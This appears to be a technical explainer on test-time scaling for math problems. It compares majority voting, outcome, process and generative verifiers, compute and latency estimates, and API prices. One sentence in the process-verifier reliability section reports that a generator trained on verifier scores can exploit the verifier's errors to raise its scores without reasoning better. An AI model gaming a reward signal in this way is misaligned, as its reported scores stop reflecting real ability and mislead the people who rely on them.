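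A larger generator may help a lot only if it is much better than the smaller one. If the two are nearly equal, most of the remaining difference would come from the verifier. This explanation would fit all three results, but it is an inference that none of the papers tests. In *TinyGSM*, training on millions of problems left the generators with similar accuracy. With one solution per problem, the smallest scored 63.1% and the 1.3-billion-parameter model 68.2%, a gap of 5.1 points. The two PaLM 2 generators were 13 points apart. Cobbe and colleagues had only about 7,500 training problems, and their largest model was far ahead of the smaller ones.

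Absolute size may also matter. A verifier with 125 million parameters may be too weak to follow a solution, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' small verifiers had billions of parameters. Separating these explanations would require training the same models on both small and large amounts of data and repeating the comparison.

Cobbe and colleagues took the success of their small verifiers as a sign that verifiers often rely on coarse cues rather than checking solutions thoroughly. *TinyGSM* contains some evidence for this. In one example, the verifier's final judgment of a correct program is right, but its intermediate scores make little sense. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies on patterns in the generator's output that may not hold elsewhere.

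### Weighting votes by the verifier's scores

Instead of returning the single best-scored solution, a program can add up the scores for each final answer and return the answer with the highest total. If solution i ends in answer aᵢ and has a score of sᵢ, this verifier-weighted vote returns the answer a that maximizes

Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a) · sᵢ.

When all solutions have equal scores, voting weighted by verifier scores is the same as a plain majority vote. An answer can win with many moderately scored solutions or a few highly scored ones.

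Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), using a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the written GSM8K solutions. Its final answers were correct 58.9% of the time with greedy decoding, 77.7% with a majority vote over 96 samples, and 85.9% with a verifier-weighted vote over 96 samples.

The scores also helped identify doubtful answers. When the researchers let the system skip the 30% of problems whose selected solutions had the lowest scores, the error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

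Uesato and colleagues found the weighted vote about one percentage point better than best-of-N. Liu, Singh and colleagues found a larger difference. With the large PaLM 2 as both generator and verifier, a plain vote scored 55.2%, best-of-64 scored 56.8%, and a weighted vote scored 60.8%. Limiting the weighted vote to the most common answers gave 61.2% at the best setting and saved computation, because the verifier did not have to score the rest.

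A weighted vote can also do worse than best-of-N. In the dog food example from the first section, two wrong solutions that end in 49 score 0.4 and 0.5. Their total of 0.9 outweighs the single correct solution, which scores 0.8. When a verifier is very accurate, adding the vote can introduce errors that the verifier alone would have avoided.

### Outcome verifiers and process verifiers

Cobbe and colleagues and *TinyGSM* use outcome verifiers. When a ten-step solution is wrong, its training label does not show which step was wrong, so the verifier has to learn this from many solutions. Process verifiers are trained on step labels, which provide this information directly.

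Uesato and colleagues trained both a process verifier and an outcome verifier. For the process verifier, annotators looked at 1,560 sampled solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and every later one counted as incorrect. The final-answer error rates were nearly the same, at 14.1% with the process verifier and 14.8% with the outcome verifier.

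The outcome and process verifiers also performed similarly when the researchers checked the reasoning behind correct answers. Among solutions with the right final answer, 11.4% of those chosen by majority vote contained a wrong step, compared with 4.4% for the outcome verifier and 3.5% for the process verifier. These percentages are rough because annotators often disagreed, but the outcome verifier clearly chose solutions with sound reasoning more often than majority voting did, even though it was trained without step labels. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally.

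Step labels made a bigger difference on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that a GPT-4-based generator wrote for 12,000 MATH problems. Annotators labeled each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. To make good use of their time, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen in a similar way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

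A process verifier scores each step, so the program has to combine the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. If one of the ten scores only 0.3, the product falls to 0.19. Multiplying puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage, since 20 steps at 0.95 give only 0.36. Taking the lowest step score avoids this, but the choice of method made little difference in their tests.

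With 1,860 samples per problem, the process verifier selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 held-out MATH problems now known as MATH-500. It outperformed both an outcome verifier and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number of samples increased. The outcome verifier was only slightly better than majority voting.

That comparison was not quite fair, because the two verifiers had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues trained smaller verifiers on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels, which came from their large process verifier or from the answer key. Verifiers trained on step labels did best at every size of training set, followed by those trained on the large verifier's whole-solution labels and then those trained on labels from the answer key. The large verifier's whole-solution labels probably worked better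 than the answer key's because it could reject solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues found so little difference because they had far fewer step labels and easier problems. Lightman and colleagues point out that, in their own data, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels also led to similar accuracy. On hard problems, most sampled solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so learning where a solution went wrong adds more information than learning only that it is wrong, which adds little.

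Process verifiers still make mistakes. In one MATH problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that both bags end up as they started. The generator counted five favorable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6, and the verifier accepted the faulty step. The correct answer is 1/3, because after Alice's move two of the six balls in Bob's bag are the color she moved, and he can return either one.

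### Step labels without annotators

Hiring people who can check competition mathematics is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to label steps automatically. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution from that point eight times, and they labeled the step good if at least one completion ended in the right answer.

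The method needs only an answer key, but it measures whether a model can reach the right answer from a step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A model may recover from a wrong step or fail to finish a solution that has been correct so far. Suppose a wrong step still leaves each completion a 10% chance of reaching the right answer. The step then gets a good label 34% of the time with four completions and 57% of the time with eight, so more completions can make the labels worse. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this when they compared the automatic labels with their own hand labels on 160 steps. The automatic labels were right 86% of the time with four completions from a 70-billion-parameter model, and less often with more. For the training data, they used a smaller model and eight completions, so those labels may have been less accurate.

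The resulting verifiers were still useful. The table shows accuracy with 256 samples per problem, in percent, for two of the fine-tuned generators that Wang, Li and colleagues tested:

| Generator and test | Majority vote | Best-of-256, outcome verifier | Best-of-256, process verifier | Weighted vote, process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| DeepSeek-67B, GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
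| LLaMA2-70B, MATH-500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-67B, MATH-500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

On MATH-500, the outcome verifier did little or no better than a vote, while the process verifier added 1.6 to 5.1 points. On GSM8K, both kinds of verifier scored well above the vote and close to each other, as Uesato and colleagues had found. In the last column, adding a vote lowered accuracy on GSM8K, where the verifier was already very good, and raised it on MATH-500, where the verifier made more mistakes.

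Many later projects label steps in a similar way. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, also describe AutoCV, an alternative that avoids the completions. It runs an outcome verifier on the partial solution before and after each step, and a sharp drop in the score suggests the step is wrong. Other researchers train generative verifiers to judge the steps.

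### Guiding a solution while it is being written

A verifier that can score partial solutions can select among them before they are complete. Yu and colleagues used an outcome verifier this way to guide the generator step by step. For example, the generator might write 20 possible first steps, of which the program keeps the five that the verifier scores highest. The generator then continues each of the five in four ways, which makes 20 candidates again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

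Yu and colleagues argue that an outcome verifier is better suited to deciding which partial solutions to continue than a verifier trained on whether each step is correct. A step can be correct without helping to reach the right answer. Their proof shows that an outcome verifier's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, which is what the decision should depend on. The labels in *Math-Shepherd* estimate much the same chance for each step.

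With 100 candidates per step, the method reached 84.7% on GSM8K with Mistral-7B and 73.7% with Llama2-7B. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of several settings for how many candidates to keep. The benefit was much larger in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The guided search solved 78.7% of the puzzles with 20 candidates per step, compared with 11.7% for a majority vote over 100 complete solutions. A bad first step often makes the puzzle impossible to solve, so discarding such steps early helps.

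Step-by-step selection does not always help. In early experiments on GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found that final-answer error was one to two points higher when they used a verifier to choose after each step than when they used it to score complete solutions.

### How reliable are process verifiers?

A process verifier works best on problems and solutions that resemble its training data, but it can still work well when they differ moderately. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs on recent high-school exams and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, which the models could not have seen. With 100 samples per question, the process verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

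A verifier can do worse when the solutions it scores look very different from those it was trained on. *Let's Verify Step by Step* came with a public set of human labels for solution steps. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a verifier trained on these labels did worse at judging LLaMA models' solutions to MATH problems than one trained on their own automatic labels. One reason they give is that the human labels describe solutions written by GPT-4, which look different from LLaMA's. Another is that their own set was four times larger.

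A verifier can also lose its advantage over majority voting when the generator improves. With Mistral-7B on MATH-500, Wang, Li and colleagues' process verifier at first reached 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for the majority vote. After they trained the generator further, the same verifier reached 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. In other tests, small verifiers did worse than a majority vote when judging a larger generator's solutions, and the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter verifiers tended to fall as the number of candidate solutions grew.

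*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which existing process verifiers typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. They also did worse than general language models that were simply prompted to critique a solution step by step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that when developers use a process verifier's scores as a training target, the generator can learn to exploit the verifier's systematic errors, raising its scores without improving its reasoning.

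A process verifier's results on MATH are therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge a newer generator's solutions to olympiad problems. A simple check is to compare the verifier with a majority vote over the same samples, which needs no training and does not depend on the verifier.

### Correct solutions that no method selects

Even good verifiers fail to pick a correct solution for many problems where the generator produced one. *TinyGSM*'s generator found at least one correct solution for 94% of the GSM8K problems in 32 samples, but its verifier, choosing from 48 samples, got only 81.5% right. A single solution was right for 68.2% of the problems, so the verifier captured about half of the possible improvement. One passage in the paper attributes the 94% to an earlier, weaker version of the generator, so the verifier may have missed even more correct solutions from the final version.

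The gap can be much wider on harder problems and with more samples. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. They selected answers by majority vote, best-of-N and weighted vote, using a publicly available model to score the solutions. The table compares coverage with accuracy after selection. Its Llama accuracy is for the selection method that improved most between 100 and 10,000 samples.

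| Generator and test | Samples | Accuracy after selection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (large), MATH-500 | 64 | 61.2% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 | 40.5% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 10,000 | 41.4% | 98.4% |

Drawing 100 times as many samples raised coverage by more than 15 points, but accuracy after selection rose by less than one. The model solved the newly covered problems in very few samples, often 1% or fewer, and a majority vote cannot find such rare solutions. A verifier could, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 solutions are correct. A verifier that accepts all 100 and rejects 99% of the wrong ones would also accept 99 wrong solutions, so about half of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

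Brown and colleagues used a general-purpose scoring model that they had not trained on Llama's solutions, so a specialized verifier would probably have done better. Lightman and colleagues' process verifier, for instance, identified a correct solution to a trigonometry problem that GPT-4 solved only once in about 1,000 attempts.

Some of the coverage might also come from lucky guesses, which no verifier could be expected to recognize. To check this, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's GSM8K solutions that reached the expected answer. More than 90% used valid reasoning. Among the 15 from problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 were valid, one was not, and the other three belonged to a problem with a mistake in the answer key. On GSM8K, at least, most of the rare correct solutions contain sound steps that a better verifier could recognize. The researchers did not repeat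 the check on MATH, where the gap was larger.

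## How many model calls does each method need?

A single solution takes one model call, a majority vote over N solutions takes N, and best-of-N takes 2N. A generative verifier that checks each solution many times can need thousands. The number of calls is only a rough guide to computation, waiting time and price, because one call may read a finished solution in a few milliseconds while another writes thousands of tokens of reasoning.

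### Counting the calls

In this table, N is the number of solutions and V is the number of times a generative verifier checks each one.

| Method | Calls to write solutions | Calls to judge them | Total | Total for N = 8, V = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote | N | 0 | N | 8 |
| Best-of-N or weighted vote, scoring verifier | N | N | 2N | 16 |
| Best-of-N, generative verifier | N | NV | N + NV | 264 |

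Counting votes takes no model calls, unless a language model merges equivalent answers, which adds one. Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues (2024), in *Orca-Math*, point out that writing and verifying 100 solutions takes 200 calls. They trained a model to solve each problem in one call instead.

Checking a solution more than once can help because a generative verifier samples its reasoning, so one check may miss a mistake that another finds. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) have the verifier end each check with "yes" or "no". A solution's score is the probability the verifier gives to "yes", averaged over all checks of that solution. They use up to 256 solutions per problem with 32 checks each, or 8,448 calls counting both solutions and checks.

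Some calls generate only one step of a solution. If a verifier guides a four-step solution with 20 candidates for each step, the method needs 80 generator calls and 80 verifier calls, but the generated text adds up to only 20 full solutions.

### From calls to computation

A language model does most of its arithmetic by multiplying its parameters by other numbers and adding up the results. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token. (A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and P then counts only those.)

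Suppose a solution has T_S tokens and a check has T_V. Writing N solutions takes 2P · T_S · N operations, and checking each of them V times takes another 2P · T_V · N · V. If λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, the total is

2P · T_S · N(1 + λV).

A single solution takes 2P · T_S operations, so the total compute is N(1 + λV) times that of one solution. For a majority vote, V is zero and the multiplier is N.

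Singhi and colleagues set λ = 2 for their fine-tuned verifiers, which could write up to 2,048 tokens per check, compared with 1,024 per solution. Generating eight solutions and checking each one 32 times then takes 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 times as much computation as generating one solution. A majority vote over 520 solutions would take the same computation, even though the verifier method makes only 264 calls. For a model that they only prompted to verify, they allowed 1,024 tokens for both tasks, so λ was 1 and the multiple would be 264. Both values of λ come from length limits, so the ratio of the actual lengths may differ.

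The formula also assumes that the generator and verifier are the same size. If the verifier has ρ times as many parameters as the generator, the relative compute is N(1 + ρλV). This also covers verifiers that score each solution once, which have V = 1 and λ = 1 because reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. The relative compute for best-of-N is then 2N with a verifier as large as the generator and 1.1N with one a tenth of the size.

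The formula counts only the tokens a model writes, so it leaves out the solution tokens a generative verifier must read. The 520 in the example becomes 776 if the verifier rereads the solution for every check, or 528 if all 32 checks of a solution share one reading.

### Three systems for GSM8K

The formula makes it possible to compare systems that use models of different sizes. Three of them score between 81% and 87% on GSM8K:

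- *Orca-Math* uses one call to a 7-billion-parameter model.
- *TinyGSM* samples 48 solutions from a 1.3-billion-parameter generator and scores them with a verifier of the same size.
- Yu and colleagues' guided search uses a generator and a verifier with 7 billion parameters each and considers 100 candidates at every step, which adds up to about 100 full solutions.

If all solutions have the same length, the computation is proportional to the number of solutions times the combined number of parameters:

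| System | Solutions × parameters (billions) | Relative to one 7B call |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B call | 1 × 7 = 7 | 1 |
| 48 samples, 1.3B generator and 1.3B verifier | 48 × 2.6 = 124.8 | about 18 |
| 100 samples, 7B generator and 7B verifier | 100 × 14 = 1,400 | 200 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter pair needs 96 calls, but its computation equals only about 18 calls to the larger model.

The solutions actually differ in length. *TinyGSM*'s models write short Python programs and leave the arithmetic to an interpreter, while the two 7-billion-parameter systems explain their steps in prose. Liu, Bubeck and colleagues report 1.8 billion tokens for their 12.3 million training problems, or about 146 tokens for a question and its program together. If a prose solution is twice as long as a program, *TinyGSM*'s relative compute falls from 18 to 9. The figure of 200 is also uncertain, because *Orca-Math*'s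 model was trained on solutions by GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and may write more per problem than Yu and colleagues' generator.

The comparison also leaves out training, which a developer pays for only once. Generating the *TinyGSM* problems, for instance, cost about $3,600.

### Long chains of reasoning

The rule of 2P operations per token works well for short solutions but underestimates the computation needed for long ones. To generate each token, the model also uses attention to process intermediate results from all earlier tokens, which it stores in memory in the KV cache. Each new token adds to the results the model must read and process for the next one, so the total computation for attention grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

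One call that generates a 15,000-token chain of reasoning produces as many tokens as 50 calls that each generate a 300-token solution, so the rule gives both the same compute. But the long chain needs about 50 times as much attention work, since 15,000² is 50 times as large as 50 × 300².

*Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that beyond 4,096 generated tokens, attention takes 10 to 1,000 times as many operations as the work with the parameters. This count includes data movement, converted into an equivalent number of operations, so the difference in arithmetic alone is smaller. The estimate also assumes a busy server, where each read of the parameters from memory serves many requests.

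Counting parameters therefore understates how much memory small models use when they write long chains. Sadhukhan and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Its parameters take up 1.2 gigabytes, but its KV cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 3.5 gigabytes. Qwen3-32B has about 50 times as many parameters, but its cache for the same length is 8 gigabytes, a little more than twice as large.

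### Why 100 samples can be as fast as one

A model reads a whole prompt in one pass but writes only one token per pass. A scoring verifier can therefore read a finished solution much faster than a generator of the same size can write it, though both do about the same amount of arithmetic. According to imec's guide *What is your GPU*, writing speed almost always depends on how fast the chip can move data, not how fast it can calculate.

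Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which one GPU (the kind of chip that runs most language models) handles short texts:

time per token = max( pP / B, 2Pb / C ).

The first term is the time it takes to read the model's P parameters from memory, at p bytes per parameter and B bytes per second. The second is the time it takes to do the arithmetic when the GPU generates b solutions at once, at C operations per second. The two happen in parallel, so the slower one determines the speed. The first term does not include b because the GPU reads the parameters once for all b solutions.

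An Nvidia H100 can read at most 3.3 trillion bytes and perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a 7-billion-parameter model with two bytes per parameter, reading the parameters takes 4.2 milliseconds per token, whether the GPU is writing one solution or 100 at once. The arithmetic takes 0.014 milliseconds per token for one solution and 1.4 milliseconds for 100. The GPU can therefore write 100 solutions of 300 tokens in the same 1.3 seconds as one. The time starts to rise only at about 300 solutions, when the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters, and it doubles at 600.

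A verifier of the same size could score all 100 solutions in about 0.4 seconds, because the GPU does not have to reread its parameters for every token. One 15,000-token chain of reasoning would take more than a minute, because the GPU has to generate the tokens one at a time.

In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on MATH-500. Going from one sample to 16 improved accuracy by nearly 10% with almost no extra delay. With 64 samples, the delay grew slightly because the GPU had to read a KV cache for each sample. To reach about 83% accuracy, a majority vote needed around nine times as many tokens as a single longer chain from the same model, but the single chain took 1.6 times as long.

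These results apply when the hardware has capacity to spare. A company that serves many customers tries to keep its GPUs fully used, and Erdil calculates that efficient set-ups for five well-known models would process between 58 and 247 requests at once. On such a system, extra samples take capacity from other requests, some of which may have to wait.

Running time also depends on which steps must wait for others. A majority vote normally finishes only when its longest solution does, and a verifier cannot judge a complete solution until the generator has written it. With eight solutions, 32 checks of each and λ = 2, a GPU could write all the solutions in parallel, then run all 256 checks in parallel. This would take about three times as long as writing one solution but use 520 times the computation.

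### What the calls cost in money

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, and charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Anthropic's *Pricing* (December 2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and $0.10 and $0.50 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Output costs five times as much as input for all three models. Reading and writing a token take about the same amount of arithmetic, so the price difference probably reflects how much longer writing occupies the hardware.

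The table compares the methods for a 100-token problem with 300-token solutions and 600-token written checks. Prices are for Claude Fable 5.2. Computation and waiting time are relative to one solution. Waiting times assume idle hardware, as in the H100 example.

| Method | Calls | Computation | Waiting time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 | 1 | 1 | $0.013 |
| Majority vote over 48 solutions | 48 | 48 | about 1 | $0.61 |
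| Best-of-48, verifier answers with one token | 96 | 96 | about 1.2 | $0.77 |
| 8 solutions, 32 written checks of each | 264 | 520 | about 3 | $7.07 |
| One 15,000-token chain of reasoning | 1 | 50 or more | 50 or more | $0.60 |

The 48-sample vote and the long chain of reasoning cost almost the same. The vote takes 48 calls and the chain takes only one, but the chain takes about 50 times as long to finish. Adding a verifier that answers with one token doubles the computation of the vote but raises the price by only a quarter, because almost all of the verifier's tokens are cheap input. The choice of model can affect the price more than the number of calls does. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the 48-sample vote costs $0.008, less than a single solution from Claude Fable 5.2.

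Extra samples can be almost free for someone who rents a whole GPU and has unused capacity on it. Erdil assumes an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, the 1.3 seconds in the earlier example cost about $0.0007, whether the GPU generates one solution or 100. A customer who pays by the token pays for all 100 solutions.

Samples for the same problem also share a prompt, which a provider can process once and reuse. With this technique, called prompt caching, the provider stores the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request starts with the same text. OpenAI calculates that with a typical discount, reading the same prompt in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as reading it once without caching, instead of ten times as much.

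A short word problem gets no discount, however, because the prompt must have at least 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's recent models and, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, at least 512 on Anthropic's current ones. Caching matters more when the prompt includes many worked examples. With a 3,000-token prompt and 300-token solutions, 48 samples from Claude Fable 5.2 cost $1.73 without caching and $0.63 with it. To get the lower price, a program has to send one request and wait for the response to begin before sending the other 47, because the stored prompt is not available until then.

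The price per token also depends on speed. Anthropic charges half the normal price for requests that can wait for processing in a batch, and twice the normal price for a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. The 48-sample vote on the 100-token problem therefore costs $0.31 in a batch, $0.61 at normal speed and $1.23 in fast mode.

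## On a fixed budget, is it better to vote, verify or use a larger model?

On a small budget, sampling more solutions and voting usually helps more than generating written checks. Written checks become worthwhile once more votes have stopped helping, mainly on hard problems. A small verifier that only gives a score uses little enough compute to add at almost any budget, as long as its scores are used in a vote. A larger model is the better choice when the smaller one rarely finds the right answer, and larger models fare better in comparisons from 2025 and 2026 than in those from 2024.

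### Training a generative verifier

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" for each solution. The solution's score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes". The model answers immediately in the simplest version, but first works through the solution in writing in the stronger one.

One of the paper's GSM8K examples shows the difference. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and Hulu and Disney Plus for $10 each, with 20% off those two. A candidate solution leaves out the word "each", prices the pair at $8 and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A verifier trained only to output a score gave this solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair costs $16 and gave the solution 0.0015.

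To learn this, the verifier needs examples of written checks, which Zhang and colleagues generated with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model. They gave Gemini a reference solution that reaches the correct answer, which makes mistakes easier to find, and discarded the checks with wrong verdicts. Discarding those checks would not have been enough without the reference solution, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time. They never gave the reference solution to the verifier itself.

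Averaging the scores from several checks limits the damage when one of them is wrong. Suppose three checks of an incorrect solution find the mistake and give 0.02, while a fourth misses it and gives 0.98. The average is 0.26, so the solution ranks low. Using just one of these checks, picked at random, would have meant a one-in-four chance of accepting it.

A 9-billion-parameter verifier raised Gemini's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. The verifier was trained only on grade-school problems, but using it to pick the best of 32 solutions also raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 28% to 44.6%. Both gains required 32 written checks per solution, and the same computation could have generated many more solutions for a majority vote.

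### Votes against written checks

Singhi and colleagues made that comparison with Llama-3.1-8B on 128 random problems from the MATH test set. They sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 checks of each solution. The verifier was the same Llama model with extra training. To create the training data, Llama wrote four solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four checks of each, with a correct solution to refer to. The researchers removed checks with wrong verdicts, balanced the number of "yes" and "no" verdicts, and fine-tuned Llama on the rest.

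At equal computation, majority voting was more accurate than the verifier on small budgets. The verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, which is at most about five of the 128 problems. Best-of-N with 32 checks per solution matched voting with a quarter of the solutions, but by the formula in the previous section, each of those solutions takes as much computation as 65 unchecked ones.

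Accuracy from majority voting leveled off at around 128 solutions. Up to that point, generating another solution was a better use of computation than running another check. Beyond it, the verifier could still pick out correct answers that were too rare to win a vote.

Singhi and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and tests. The table shows computation relative to voting. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter verifiers had the extra training, while the larger models only received instructions to check solutions.

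| Model | Test | To match voting | Gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost 100% | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA Diamond | not given | 2.5% | 256× |

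Several of these gains are small for the size of the test. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a 2.5% gain is less than one problem. The evidence that voting takes less compute at first is stronger than the evidence for how much the verifier eventually adds.

When the budget was large enough for the verifier to beat voting, its advantage was largest on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, at up to 30%, and much smaller on the easiest. The 30% is relative, so it could mean a rise in accuracy from 40% to 52%. On easy problems the correct answer usually wins the vote already, so a verifier has few errors to correct.

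### More solutions or more checks?

Someone who uses a generative verifier has to divide the budget between generating solutions and checking them. If there are too few solutions, they may all be wrong, and the verifier may not recognize a correct one without enough checks.

Singhi and colleagues found the numbers of solutions and checks that performed best at each budget and fitted a curve to them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the total computation. With 100 times the computation, it should therefore be best to generate about 14 times as many solutions and check each one about 6 times as often. The exponents were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. They conclude that solutions should scale 1.5 to 2 times as fast as checks, meaning that the exponent for solutions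 should be 1.5 to 2 times the exponent for checks.

A better verifier needs fewer checks. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier matched the accuracy of the same model without the extra training, using as little as one sixteenth of the computation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) also found that small models make poor judges without training. On identical sets of solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, majority voting was more accurate than asking the model to judge in all four tests with models below 7 billion parameters. At 7 billion, judging was 2.0 points behind on GSM8K and 1.3 points behind on MATH-500, differences too small to distinguish from chance with 150 questions. Because judging takes extra computation, voting is the better choice here even if the two are equally accurate.

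The budget could also go to mixture-of-agents, in which several model calls each propose a solution and later calls read the proposals and combine them into a new one. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with voting, using Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. At up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer, mixture-of-agents reached 71.4% and voting 68.7%. However, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that voting did better than mixture-of-agents, best-of-N and repeated revision on MATH, AIME and GPQA. That study ran the methods that used the most computation only once, so their scores are less certain. For math, the case for replacing voting with mixture-of-agents is weak.

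### Scores without written reasoning

A discriminative verifier, which scores a solution without writing any text, avoids most of the computation that checking requires. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one with 1.5 billion parameters. For training data, they collected solutions to 32,000 math problems from ten models, with one solution per problem from each model. They then removed the problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, which left 11,420 groups of solutions.

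The verifier learned to rank solutions to the same problem. For each pair of a correct solution with score r₊ and a wrong one with score r₋, training minimized

−log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the correct solution scores 2 higher, σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, compared with a loss of 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. A second term keeps the scores close to zero.

The generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model. The verifier read only its final written solution, not the long chain of reasoning before it, which also saves computation. Montgomery and colleagues tried best-of-N and two hybrid rules that combine scores with votes. One hybrid is the verifier-weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer. The other, pessimistic verification, takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few votes:

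average score − α · ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of solutions, n is the number that gave this answer, and α is 0.5.

The rules can disagree. Suppose 32 solutions include these three answers, and the other 11 solutions all have different answers and low scores:

| Answer | Votes | Average score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 0.60 | **7.2** | 0.47 |
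| 75 | 8 | 0.80 | 6.4 | **0.61** |
| 90 | 1 | **0.95** | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Plain and weighted votes both return 60. Pessimistic verification returns 75, because eight solutions are enough to make that answer's higher average score credible. Best-of-N returns 90 if no other solution scores above 0.95.

With 32 solutions per problem, the accuracies in percent were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
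|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The small verifier alone did worse than voting on all three math tests, but combining it with voting did better than voting alone on all four tests. The gains are only 0.5 to 2.5 points. They are credible because they are consistent across tests, but their exact size is uncertain because each AIME has just 30 problems.

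The improvement from scoring solutions takes very little extra compute. On AIME 2025, generating 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, and scoring them added 2% to that. Having Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, write one check of each solution added more than 150%.

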